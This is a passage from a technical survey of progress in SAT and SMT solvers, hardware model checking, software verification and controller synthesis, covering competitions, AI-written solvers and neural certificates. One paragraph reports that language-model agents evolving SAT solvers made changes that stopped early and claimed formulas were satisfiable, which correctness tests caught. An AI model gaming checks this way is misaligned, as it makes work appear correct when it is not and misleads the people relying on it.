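Progress in competitions does not always carry over to applications. Many verification tools call a solver thousands of times on slightly different formulas. Biere and colleagues cite a test of this kind by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva on optimisation problems. It compared the competition winners from 2016 to 2020 with the much older MiniSat and found an improvement in only two families. But CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin in another task that calls the solver repeatedly.

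### Optimisation solvers and other algorithms

Mixed-integer programming solvers maximize or minimize a linear expression under linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. Neural network verifiers sometimes use these solvers. Mixed-integer programming is NP-hard, as SAT is. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared solvers from both ends of that period. On average, better algorithms made them about 50 times faster and better hardware about 20 times, or about 1,000 times in total. The speedup varied greatly between problems. The average understates the progress because it leaves out problems that new solvers finish in seconds and old ones cannot finish in any reasonable time.

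Robert Bixby's earlier test of a single commercial product, CPLEX, gave a much higher figure. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012), he reported that CPLEX became about 29,000 times faster on the same machine between its 1991 and 2007 versions. The largest jump came in 1998, when the developers implemented a backlog of ideas theorists had published years before. Progress may not continue at the same rate once such a backlog is used up.

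Katja Grace compared progress in SAT solving, chess, factoring large numbers and other fields in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. For SAT solvers, results from the competitions then available suggested an improvement of only 5 to 15% a year, with large differences between problems. Retrospective surveys, which used problems chosen afterwards, showed much faster progress. Extrapolations from such surveys therefore depend on how the problems were chosen.

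### Solvers that AI agents write

Language models first improved individual parts of SAT solvers. AutoSAT, by Sun and others, used them to rewrite the rules that guide the search. The resulting solvers beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 problem sets, but beat the much stronger Kissat on only 4.

AE-Kissat-MAB, which won the 2025 competition, is an existing solver that its developers optimised with a language model. In the results that Codel and colleagues presented, it solved 327 of 400 problems, and the runner-up, Kissat-public, solved 321. AE-Kissat-MAB led because it solved more satisfiable formulas, 173 against 163. It solved slightly fewer unsatisfiable ones, 154 against 158. In verification terms, it was better at finding violations and a little worse at proving that none exist. The gain over the previous year was also small. When Pollitt and colleagues ran the same 400 problems without requiring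 proofs, AE-Kissat-MAB solved 340 and the 2024 winner solved 334.

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents more freedom. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five 2024 solvers and let the agents plan and write changes to the whole code base over 70 cycles. Each new version had to pass correctness tests before being timed on the 2024 problems using 800 processors. On the 2025 problems, which were not used during this process, the three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344, while AE-Kissat-MAB solved 334 on the same machines. SATLUTION did not compete officially.

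The process needed human guidance. In an early trial without the rules that Yu and colleagues later supplied, 7 of 20 cycles failed and 8 produced much worse solvers. Some of the agents' changes made the solver stop early and predict that a formula was satisfiable. The correctness tests could catch this because a claimed solution is easy to check.

In 2026 agents began writing solvers from scratch. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) took 31,809 competition formulas from 189 families, where the formulas in a family share an origin, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write a solver for each family. They gave the agent 80% of each family's formulas and tested its solver on the rest. On average, a solver took an hour and a half and cost $37 to produce.

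Green and colleagues averaged the solvers' running times, counting each unsolved formula as twice the 600-second limit. By this measure, the specialists did 12 times better than the best of four recent competition winners for each family, or 5 times better when the time to check the answers was included. They were ahead in 121 families. The results varied widely between families. In one, the specialist was about 323,000 times better. In another, it was 917 times better on solving time alone but worse overall, because its proofs took so long to check.

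The agents recognised what a formula had originally described and applied a known method that suits it, rather than inventing new algorithms. In one family, the problem is whether a number of rooks fit on a chessboard. A general solver works only with the clauses, but a specialist solver counts the rows and proves that there are too many rooks. This kind of gain depends on having many similar formulas. In simulations, writing a specialist became the best choice for most families only once there were more than 2,000 formulas to solve.

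Green and colleagues also tested the specialists inside five existing systems. The specialists beat the built-in methods in two systems that check whether circuits are equivalent, but not in CBMC and Kani, which verify software. This is partly because CBMC and Kani reuse work from one solver call to the next, which the specialists cannot yet do. The fivefold average therefore overstates what a software verifier would gain today.

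The 2026 competition put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate sub-tracks, where they can win a separate award but no regular prize, according to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. Green and colleagues report that a general solver built from over a hundred of their prototypes won "the SAT track". "SAT" here probably refers to satisfiable formulas, because it did in the 2025 results and because they list a different solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, as the overall winner.

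SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a competing research group, reports 276 solved problems for that winner. The best parallel solver solved 300 with 32 cores and a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 301 with 800 cores and a limit of 200 seconds. If the tracks shared one problem set, as this comparison assumes, allowing 32 times as much processor time as in the sequential track added only 25 solved problems, and the last fivefold increase added one of those. The extra cores did produce answers much sooner.

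### From solved counts to problem size

The number of solved problems fell from 327 in 2025 to 276 in 2026, but the problems changed, so the drop doesn't mean that solvers got worse. The SAT Competition call for 2025 asked each team for 20 new problems. At least ten of them had to take MiniSat more than a minute but the team's own solver less than an hour. As solvers improve, this rule lets in harder problems, so yearly totals can stay level through decades of progress.

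Re-runs avoid this difficulty by using the same problems for every solver, but they count problems solved rather than measure how large a problem each solver can handle. Suppose a set contains 100 formulas of equal size, and an old solver needs 6,000 seconds for each. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula, it solves none. A solver that is 25% faster needs 4,800 seconds for each and solves all 100, yet the largest formula it can handle may be hardly any larger. Similarly, Kissat-MAB solved about 40 times as many of the 2022 problems as Grasp, but it can't necessarily handle formulas 40 times as large.

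The sets also leave out many of the largest problems, including any formula too large for anyone to run. Fichte and colleagues rejected the competition problems of 2002 to 2019 because some were too big to run on the 1999 computer. In 2025, several solver runs crashed when they reached 20 GB of memory, and Codel and colleagues asked whether to limit the size of future problems.

A better test would use problems that grow in regular steps, such as the unrolled circuits of Zhang and colleagues, and record how many steps each generation of solvers can handle. Running the old competition winners on those circuits would show how many steps thirty years of better algorithms have added, both for systems whose solving time grows linearly and, separately, for those whose solving time grows exponentially.

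## Records from SMT solvers and model checkers

Since the early 1980s, model checkers have used four main methods to explore the states of systems, and the two newest rely on SAT solvers. Competition records suggest that changes of method improved model checkers more than advances in SAT solvers did.

### Four ways to explore states

One example is a 32-bit counter that starts at 0, adds 2 at every step and returns to 0 after its highest even value. The specification is that it never shows 7. This is obviously true because the counter only shows even numbers, but the four methods need very different amounts of work to prove it.

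*Model Checking* (Clarke and Lerda) traces the field to Clarke and Emerson in 1981 and, independently, Queille and Sifakis in 1982. The early tools listed reachable states one by one. On the counter, such a tool would have to store all 2,147,483,648 even values to show that the counter never reaches 7. *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) puts the limit of published tools of this kind at 10⁸ reachable states.

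Burch and colleagues instead stored whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes/no questions about bits. For example, 7 of the 16 possible states of four bits satisfy (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d). A diagram of this set contains four questions if the bits are in the order a, b, c, d, and six if the order is a, c, b, d. With 20 such pairs of bits, the diagram contains 40 questions if each pair stays together, and about two million if the first bits of all the pairs come before the second bits.

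The model checker starts with a diagram of the initial states, adds every state that is one more step away, and repeats this until the diagram stops changing. This is easy to check because each set of states has only one diagram once the order of the questions is fixed. For the counter, the diagrams stay small, but the simplest version of this loop still needs two billion rounds.

"Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond" introduced the method at a conference in 1990. The 1992 journal version applied it to a simple processor pipeline that reads two numbers from four registers, combines them and writes back the result. With 12-bit registers, the pipeline has about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. The diagram of its transitions grew only linearly with register width, because each bit position passes little more than a carry bit to the next. An 8-bit version took 42,000 nodes and 22 minutes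 on a workstation of the time. Burch and colleagues warned that the diagrams would quickly become unmanageable if the pipeline could also multiply.

State counts exaggerate this advance. A hundred unconnected light switches have 2¹⁰⁰ states, more than the pipeline, but a tool can check a requirement on each switch separately by looking at 200 cases in total. Going from 10⁸ states to the pipeline's 1.5 × 10²⁹ is an increase from about 27 bits to about 97, less than a factor of four. Refinements published in 1991 handled more than 10¹²⁰ states, or about 400 bits.

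Small circuits can also be harder than large ones. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2007* (Biere and Jussila, 2007) reports that the smallest problem none of the 19 tools solved had 61 latches. That circuit has at most 2.3 × 10¹⁸ states, fewer than the 10²⁰ in the title of the 1990 paper *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond*.

Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Edmund Clarke and Yunshan Zhu introduced bounded model checking in 1999. To look for a violation after k steps, the tool gives a SAT solver the formula

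I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ B(sₖ)

Here I describes the initial states, T a single step and B the bad states. The formula contains k copies of the circuit, regardless of how many states the circuit has. One of the 1999 test cases was a 16-bit multiplier, a kind of circuit that decision diagrams can't handle. On the counter, the method can rule out 7 for the first hundred or thousand steps, but it would need about two billion steps to cover every value. Researchers later found ways to turn bounded results into full proofs. The best known is Kenneth McMillan's interpolation (2003), which uses the solver's refutation to summarize the states the system can reach.

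Aaron Bradley's IC3, also called property-directed reachability, avoids long unrollings. It works backwards from a bad state and queries a SAT solver about one step at a time. The counter could reach 7, which is 0…0111 in binary, only from 5. IC3 tries to shorten the description of the bad state, and the last bit is enough, because an even value never leads to an odd one. The clause "the last bit is 0" excludes two billion values at once, so IC3 doesn't have to exclude 7, 5 and 3 separately. The clause is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out 7, so the proof is complete.

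On harder systems, IC3 keeps a series of clause sets. The first covers every state reachable within one step, the second every state reachable within two, and so on. The proof is finished when two neighbouring sets become equal. IC3 also has a bad worst case, because some circuits need an enormous number of clauses before that happens.

### What each change of method added

The 2007 competition ran old and new methods on the same 344 problems, with the same limits of 15 minutes and 1.5 GB. The table shows two pairs of tools. Each pair consists of a decision-diagram tool and a SAT-based tool from the same research group.

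| Tool | Method | Violations found | Proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nusmv-bdd | Decision diagrams | 13 | 34 | 47 |
| nusmv-bmc | Bounded model checking | 193 | 0 | 193 |
| pdtrav-bdd | Decision diagrams | 42 | 83 | 125 |
| pdtrav-itp | Interpolation | 170 | 78 | 248 |

SAT-based methods found many more violations, but in the second pair, decision diagrams proved slightly more properties than interpolation did. The totals also depend on the mix of problems. One suite supplied 175 of the 344 problems, and 166 of those 175 contained violations.

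IC3 first competed in 2010. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2014* (Cabodi, Loiacono and colleagues, 2016) tracked which problems moved between solved and unsolved from one edition of the competition to the next. The last two columns of this table cover the problems that no tool had solved in the previous edition.

| Year | Problems | Solved by any tool | Average latches | Old unsolved problems run again | Solved this time |
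|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 344 | 307 | 582 | – | – |
| 2008 | 645 | 597 | 450 | 37 | 12 |
| 2010 | 818 | 792 | 562 | 48 | 33 |
| 2011 | 465 | 422 | 941 | 26 | 8 |
| 2012 | 310 | 216 | 2,166 | 43 | 15 |
| 2013 | 248 | 183 | 13,299 | 48 | 14 |
| 2014 | 230 | 154 | 15,098 | 59 | 4 |

The tools solved more than two thirds of the old unsolved problems in 2010, compared with about a third in most editions. IC3 probably explains only part of this jump. Two years had passed since the previous edition, and at the usual rate the tools would have solved a little over half in two editions. The organisers had also introduced newer processors and raised the memory limit from 1.5 to 7 GB.

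The breakdown of the 2014 winner's results is stronger evidence. The winner, SUPROVE, is a version of Berkeley's ABC that simplifies a circuit and then tries many methods. Of the 124 problems it solved, IC3 settled 40 and bounded model checking 24. Another 34 became so simple that the tool no longer had to reason about steps. Random simulation steered towards rare states settled 16, interpolation 6 and decision diagrams 4. These counts depend partly on which methods the tool tried first, but decision diagrams had clearly lost their central role.

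Better SAT solvers seem to have contributed less to model checkers' progress than one might expect. Cabodi and colleagues remark that most tools did not use the latest solvers. Of the 19 model checkers entered in 2014, 15 used some version of MiniSat, although newer solvers had long beaten it in the SAT competitions. The newest solvers' advantage can also shrink when a tool calls them repeatedly, so the gains measured on SAT competition problems cannot simply be added to those of model checkers.

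Progress since then looks slower. In 2025, Preiner and colleagues ran the 2020 version of ABC's Superprove alongside the new entrants. It solved 255 of 330 safety problems, and the winner, rIC3, solved 274 in about the same processor time. The five-year-old tool tied for third place by problems solved, although it could not produce the certificates that the rules now require for proofs. The set excluded problems that every 2025 entrant solved within ten seconds, so the comparison shows progress only on the harder problems. Research on IC3's method, property-directed reachability, continues 16 years after IC3's first competition. *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026) includes papers on new parallel and certificate-aware versions of the method.

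### Has any set of problems stayed fixed?

The share of problems solved fell from 97% in 2010 to 67% in 2014, while the average circuit grew 27-fold. Both changes reflect the choice of problems rather than the tools' ability, since the organisers had removed easy problems and added large industrial ones, many of them from IBM. Among the IBM circuits, Cabodi and colleagues saw no significant trend in difficulty as size increased. The average size also does not show how large a circuit the tools can handle, because it includes unsolved problems.

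Later editions kept changing the mix of problems. For 2025, the organisers started with 20,532 candidates, removed 5,412 easy ones and drew at random from the rest, with a cap for each of 12 families. Such changes can affect scores a lot. The model checker AVR solved 200 of 321 problems on circuits with arrays in HWMCC's published results for 2024, and 114 of 310 in 2025.

The liveness track comes closest to a fixed set. Liveness specifications require that something eventually happens, for example that a circuit answers every request. The competition reused its liveness problems three times:

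- The 2011 and 2012 editions had the same 118 problems. All tools together solved 103, then 101.
- The 2014 and 2015 editions had the same 223. According to Biere and Heljanko (2015), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition Report*, the best tool of 2015 solved 176, against 177 for the best a year earlier. The time limit had risen from 15 minutes to an hour, but the machines were smaller.
- The 264 problems of 2017 returned in 2025, when nuXmv solved 220 and the 2020 version of Superprove solved 182.

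The first two pairs are only a year apart, and neither shows any gain. The third could support a real trend, because HWMCC (2017) used the same time limit, memory limit and number of cores as the 2025 competition. But each of those years had only one official liveness entrant. The gap between 182 and 220 also partly reflects processor time, since nuXmv used nearly four times as much as Superprove. Running the 2017 winner on the 2025 machines would give a cleaner comparison.

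From 2012, another track, called "deep bound", measured reach more directly by counting how many steps each tool could prove free of violations on safety problems that nobody had solved. The number of steps is a real unit of problem size, but the scoring made most of the differences look small. A tool that reached bound k on a problem scored 1 − 1/(k + 2), so going from 8 steps to 98 raised the score only from 0.90 to 0.99. The reported bounds could show how depth has grown if someone ran old and new tools on the same circuits.

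Results on Intel's circuits give a rough idea of progress on industrial designs. In 2007, all 19 tools together solved 9 of 42 Intel circuits. The 2014 set had 24, which the organisers had kept because they were hard, and the tools solved 15 of them. In 2015, the tools had four times as long and still left 9 Intel circuits unsolved.

### Proofs that a neural network proposes

*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) used neural networks to find proofs about conventional hardware. The method looks for a ranking function, which assigns a number to every state. In one example, a buffer's 3-bit counter rises to 7, falls to 0 and rises again. Suppose the specification says that the buffer always becomes full again. The ranking function can then be the number of steps left until the buffer is full. This number falls at every step and cannot go below zero, so the buffer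 must eventually fill.

In general, the tool first builds a small automaton that detects violations. A violation would have to pass through certain marked states infinitely often. The ranking function must never rise, and must fall whenever the system leaves a marked state. A function that never rises and takes only finitely many values can't fall infinitely often, so a valid ranking function proves that no violation exists.

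Giacobbe and colleagues train a small network to act as this function, using random simulations of the circuit. An SMT solver then checks the two conditions for every possible step. If it finds a step that breaks them, they add that step to the training data and train the network again. The proof is sound even though the network learned from examples, because the final check covers all steps.

The researchers tested the method on 194 problems with time limits of up to five hours. Averaged over those limits, it completed 60% more problems than ABC, 34% more than nuXmv and 11% more than the leading commercial tool. It was at least ten times faster than the academic tools on 34% of the problems. If a specification is false, no valid ranking function exists, but the training loop's failure to find one doesn't prove the specification false. This is a single demonstration on problems that the researchers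 selected, so it doesn't show that neural certificates would outperform other tools on the competition's larger industrial circuits.

Btor2-Select, which competed in 2025, made more modest use of machine learning, using it to choose among existing model checking methods for each problem. It came third on bit-vector circuits, solving 240 of 330 problems to the winner's 267, and used little more than half as much processor time as the winner. By 2026 researchers were also using language models to write hardware specifications, and Dutertre and Könighofer's volume includes a framework for evaluating these specification generators.

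### How SMT solvers work and how far they have spread

An SMT solver divides the work between a SAT solver and specialised theory solvers. Suppose x and y are real numbers and the formula is

(x ≤ 2 ∨ y ≥ 7) ∧ (x ≥ 4) ∧ (x + y ≤ 10)

The SMT solver replaces each comparison with a Boolean variable, which gives (p ∨ q) ∧ r ∧ s. The SAT core might first make p, r and s true. The arithmetic solver finds that x cannot be both at most 2 and at least 4, so the core adds the clause (¬p ∨ ¬r). The core must now make q true. The arithmetic solver finds that x ≥ 4 and y ≥ 7 force the sum to be at least 11, so the core adds (¬q ∨ ¬r ∨ ¬s). The two added clauses leave no satisfying assignment, which rules out infinitely many pairs of numbers.

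Other theories have their own solvers. A solver for arrays, for example, uses the rule that reading a position returns the last value written there. For bit-vectors, many solvers translate the whole problem into a Boolean formula. Multiplication then takes a lot of computation, because a single 32-bit product becomes thousands of clauses, but the SMT solver benefits directly from improvements to the SAT solver.

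The SMT competition has run since 2005, but its tracks measure different skills. In SMT-COMP's *QF_ABV (Unsat Core Track)* (2017), three solvers ran on 4,673 problems about arrays and bit-vectors. They scored points for discarding as much of a contradictory formula as possible while keeping the contradiction, which has little to do with the largest formula a solver can handle. SMT-COMP (2025) published data for each problem and solver, which would allow detailed comparisons within that year.

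The clearest long-run record is of how much solvers are used. Neha Rungta of Amazon Web Services reported in *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (2022) that the company's policy checker, Zelkova, went from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion in five years. Amazon's customers write policies that state who may access their data and under what conditions. Zelkova translates a policy into a formula and uses a solver to check, for instance, whether the policy allows any request from a member of the public. The solver either finds such a request or proves that none exists.

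The millionfold increase is in the number of questions, not their size. Policies are short and their language has no loops. Thousands of customers need answers to the same few questions, so Amazon could write the specifications once and hide them behind a simple setting or warning. The record shows that formal verification can become practical enough for routine use, which matters for a system that has to check many small pieces of AI-written code. It is not evidence that a solver could handle one very large object, such as the weights of a frontier model.

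### Software verifiers

Programs are harder to model check than circuits of similar size, because a loop may run any number of times and a program can keep requesting memory. Some tools unroll loops a fixed number of times. Others replace the program's data with a few yes/no facts, such as "the lock is held". When this simplified program has a violation that the real one cannot produce, the tool adds another fact and tries again. Microsoft's SLAM used this approach in the early 2000s to check whether Windows device drivers followed the operating system's rules, such as never acquiring a lock they already hold.

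The software verification competition, SV-COMP, is the largest public test of such tools. The 2026 competition ran 61 verifiers on C programs and 11 on Java programs (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*). Its collection had 36,402 tasks in C, a fifth more than two years earlier, and 1,731 in Java. This growth does not measure progress in the tools, since contributors can add thousands of tasks without any tool improving.

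The scores are also hard to compare over time. A verifier loses far more points for a wrong proof than it earns for a correct one, and the score for a group of categories is not the sum of the individual category scores (SV-COMP 2026). But a single edition could support a controlled comparison, because it includes tools that nobody is developing any more. In 2026, only 43 of the 72 verifiers had the active support of a team. Comparing the verifiers' results task by task could show how much newer tools have gained.

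### Designs that engineers keep checkable

Chip makers had a strong reason to adopt formal verification because they can't patch a circuit's wiring after manufacture. In 1994, a flaw in the division unit of Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million. In 2009, Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that formal verification had replaced coverage-driven testing for the Core i7 processor's execution cluster, the part that carries out its elementary instructions. The project took about twenty person-years.

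Such results depend on dividing the work well. In 2023, a team proved a double-precision divider correct in seven and a half hours of computing time by splitting the proof into smaller ones. Engineers can do this because they have an exact specification of what each stage of a divider should produce.

Without such divisions, model checking soon reaches its limits. Giacobbe and colleagues note that verifying even a small circuit module can take days or may never finish, so engineers often settle for a bounded check. The median chip project still spends 60% of its time on verification of all kinds. Cabodi and colleagues report that most semiconductor companies rely on model checking to some extent, but that it has mostly not replaced simulation.

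One of the competition's industrial examples shows how much engineers' knowledge can contribute. The verification company Oski Technology submitted checks for the crossbar of the OpenSPARC T1, a unit that moves data between eight processor cores, four cache banks and other parts of the chip. Engineers had worked out that the checks only needed to cover the first 24 clock cycles. The hardest check compares the data leaving the crossbar with the data that entered it, and the automatic tools of 2014 could not easily cover 24 cycles of it. People had to design simplifications by hand to reduce the number of cycles needed.

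## Controller synthesis and the number of state variables

Researchers describe controller synthesis as a game between the controller and its environment.

### Synthesis as a game

In each round the controller picks an action and the environment picks everything the controller can't choose, such as a gust of wind or a new request. The controller wins if the specification holds. A synthesis tool looks for a strategy that wins however the environment plays, and that strategy is the finished controller. In games with finitely many states and the kinds of specification discussed here, one side always has a winning strategy. If the environment has it, no controller can meet the specification, which is then called unrealizable, and the environment's strategy is the proof.

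The state of a car driving towards a wall can be described by two variables, its distance d from the wall in metres and its speed v in metres per second. Full braking slows the car by between 4 and 5 metres per second every second, depending on the condition of the road, which is part of the environment. In the worst case the car needs v²/8 metres to stop, or 50 metres at 20 metres per second. The controller can therefore guarantee that the car stops in time from every state with d ≥ v²/8. From any other state the car can crash even under full braking, although the crash may still be seconds away. For most machines nobody has a formula for this boundary, so the tool has to compute it.

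### Grids, value functions and certificates

Cell-based synthesis finds the boundary by brute force, deleting cells until only safe ones remain. With 100 cells per variable, the car needs 10,000 cells. A machine with six state variables needs 10¹², and each additional variable multiplies that by 100. If computing power doubles every two years, a hundredfold increase takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years. A drone usually has twelve state variables (position, velocity, three angles and their rates of change), so going from six variables to twelve would take about 80 years.

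Coarser cells make the grid smaller, but a cell that covers a tenth of all possible angles is often too coarse to prove anything, and even with ten cells per variable, twelve variables need 10¹² cells. Dividing the problem helps more. If the twelve variables formed three groups of four that didn't affect each other, three grids of 10⁸ cells would be enough, even with a hundred cells per variable. In a real drone the groups do affect each other, because tilting changes the direction of thrust.

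Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a safety margin for each state instead of a yes or no. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest unsafe state, counted as negative inside the unsafe region. The computation starts with V₀(x) = l(x) and repeats

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min( l(x), max over u of min over w of Vₖ(x′) )

where u is the controller's action, w is the environment's and x′ is the state they lead to. Vₖ(x) is the smallest margin over the next k steps if both sides play as well as they can. The controller wins from the states where the margin never becomes negative. As the time step shrinks to zero, this rule becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which gives the method its name.

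The margins also determine the best action in each state, but standard solvers store them on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable and four bytes per cell, five variables take 40 GB and six take 4 TB. In 2005 Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin demonstrated the method on a pursuit game between two aircraft, using three state variables in total. Solvers that use full grids have since handled about five or six variables. By the calculation above, faster hardware would have added one or two variables in that time.

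A certificate avoids the grid. It is a single function whose properties imply that the controller works. A barrier certificate B proves safety if it meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every state where the system may start.
2. B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, the controller has an action that keeps the rate of change of B at or above −αB(x), whatever the environment does. Here α is a positive constant.

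The third condition lets B shrink towards zero but never cross it. For the car, B = d − v²/8 works as long as the car starts with enough room to stop. When the car brakes fully, with deceleration a, the distance d falls at rate v and the speed v falls at rate a, so B changes at rate −v + va/4, which is never negative because a is at least 4.

A Lyapunov certificate is a function V that proves a system settles at a target state. V must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else in some region around it, and decreasing along every path through that region. For example, if x is the error in a room's temperature and a controller makes x change at the rate −x, then V = x² works because it changes at the rate −2x². The proof covers all starting states with V below some value c, provided those states all lie inside the region.

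A polynomial of degree four in twelve variables has only 1,820 coefficients, compared with 10²⁴ cells for the full grid. But a safe controller may have no certificate of that form, so a failed search does not rule one out. The certificate's conditions also have to hold at infinitely many states, which can be hard to check.

### Reactive synthesis since 2014

For systems with purely digital signals, the main record of progress is the reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP. The first competition, in 2014, had five tools and was limited to finite-state systems and safety specifications (Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues, 2015, *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)*). The 2016 competition added a track for full linear temporal logic, which also covers liveness (*The 3rd Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2016)*, 2016). By 2025 that track had 1,586 specifications, and each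 tool had an hour and 160 GB of memory per specification. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 and the runner-up, SemML, solved 1,295, according to *Natural Synthesis* (2026).

Some of these specifications differ only in a parameter. One family describes a detector that sends a signal when all n clients have reported, then starts again. The competition includes versions for ten values of n, up to 27. The controller must remember which clients have reported, so a list of its states would have about 134 million entries at n = 27. The same controller takes fewer than twenty lines in the hardware language Verilog.

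*Natural Synthesis* uses this gap by having OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write a Verilog design for each specification, or an environment strategy if it judged the specification unrealizable. The model checker nuXmv then checked the answer and returned a counterexample if it was wrong. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 specifications at the first attempt, 1,449 after one round of feedback and 1,467 after two. With reasoning switched off, it solved 123 at the first attempt.

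Synthesis from linear temporal logic is 2EXPTIME-complete, but this method only has to guess a short answer and check it by model checking, which is a much easier problem. A wrong guess doesn't affect soundness, but if the model never finds a correct answer, the method can't determine whether one exists. The comparison with the older tools is also uneven. A large language model uses far more hardware, and because the specifications are public, its training data may still include similar problems, even though the researchers removed names and comments.

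For each of 57 families, they also asked for a single design that works for every n. No algorithm can solve this problem in general, or even check every proposed answer. The researchers checked each design only up to the largest n in the competition, so a design that passed may still fail for a larger n.

### Physical systems with neural controllers

The annual ARCH competition covers physical systems. Most of its categories concern verification, so the controller is fixed and only the environment's behavior can vary. Many of the tools use reachability analysis. They start with a set of possible states, compute a set that encloses every state the system can reach a moment later, and repeat this up to a time limit. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for that period.

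The number of state variables matters much less when the dynamics are linear, because multiplying by a matrix can advance a whole set of states at once. *ARCH COMP23 Category Report Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Linear Continuous Dynamics* includes one problem with versions from 125 to a million state variables, and another with 200 to 2,000.

Neural network controllers are a much harder case. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, applied four tools to twelve such systems.

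| System | State variables | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | Three tools proved it |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advice given | Proofs for some initial climb rates, violations for others |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | At least three tools proved each of three controllers |
| Unicycle | 4 | Three tools proved it |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Two tools proved one controller, three refuted the other |
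| Robot navigation | 4 | At least two tools proved each of two controllers |
| Cart with balancing pole | 4 | Proof only for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Proof only for a smaller starting set |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | All four tools proved it |
| Attitude control | 6 | Three tools proved it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Two tools proved it |
| Airplane | 12 | Three tools refuted it |

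The two systems that no tool fully solved have four state variables, while the quadrotor has twelve, so other features evidently matter more than the number of variables within this range. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten seconds the specification covers, while the quadrotor's acts only 50 times. Each step can make the enclosing set a little looser. CORA succeeded on the cart only after shrinking the starting range of each variable to 40%, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. In the docking problem, the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear specification.

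The quadrotor result is also more limited than its twelve variables suggest. The proof covers five seconds of flight, and six of the variables start at exactly zero. The other six start within ranges. The tool CROWN-Reach divided this starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. A third tool, JuliaReach, could prove the property only when each of the six ranges was a hundred times narrower, which makes the starting set 10¹² times smaller. Synthesizing a controller on a grid would determine, for every starting state, whether the controller is guaranteed to work.

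Unusually, this category used the same twelve systems and the same machines in 2025 and 2026, and the outcomes were essentially unchanged. JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several problems, for example taking 14 minutes instead of 40 for the double pendulum, but the speedup didn't settle any system that had been open. One year is too short to establish a trend.

Changing the controller made a much larger difference. The navigation problem has one network trained in the ordinary way and another trained on whole sets of states to make it easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds on the other. All the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, so these results don't show whether such training would help as much with a large model.

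### Learned certificates

Since the late 2010s, researchers have increasingly trained neural networks to serve as certificates. As with the neural ranking functions for circuits, the network learns from sampled states, and a sound final check covers every state. Here a neural network verifier can do the final check.

A neural certificate replaces the grid with a network that may have only a few thousand parameters. The verifier splits the state space only where its bounds are too loose, so it can check large regions in one step. A valid certificate also covers an unlimited period, unlike reachability analysis up to a time limit.

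The neural network verification competition has two sets of problems of this kind. One, cersyve, comes from a collection of nine common control tasks with two to six state variables. Each task has two networks of about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, one with a pre-trained certificate and one with a fine-tuned certificate. The networks include the system's dynamics and controller, so an ordinary verifier can check them. The verifier must prove that the certificate excludes every unsafe state and that the system never leaves the region the certificate marks as safe.

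The 2026 competition used 12 of these networks and allowed about 90 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. If the 12 networks are six pairs, the even split may mean that the pre-trained certificates failed and the fine-tuned ones held. SuperSimple, which uses bound propagation without splitting, found the six counterexamples but completed none of the proofs.

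The other set, LSNC-ReLU, concerns a Lyapunov function V that serves as a certificate for a drone moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables. A network with 275 parameters encodes the whole problem. Each specification covers a ring of states where V lies between c₁ and c₂. If V always decreases inside the ring, the drone must move inwards until V reaches c₁. Two tools settled all 80 problems, proving 68 and refuting 12.

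No other tool proved any of the 68. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty here too. PyRAT, one of the tools that failed, had proved 15 of the 18 properties of the far larger VGGNet16, although it had much more time for each.

The drone proofs also simplify the problem by replacing the equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so the verifier doesn't have to handle sines and cosines. To apply the result to the original equations, someone would have to prove a bound on the difference between the network and the equations.

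Verifiers for such certificates are still improving. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team reports that a new technique more than halved the time needed to verify neural Lyapunov functions. A twofold speed-up would let a grid method handle only 0.15 more state variables. Learned certificates should gain more, because the computation they require isn't tied to a fixed number of cells. But both competition sets stop at six state variables, which is also about the limit for full grids, so they show a large gain in speed but not yet in dimension.

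### The state of a general AI agent

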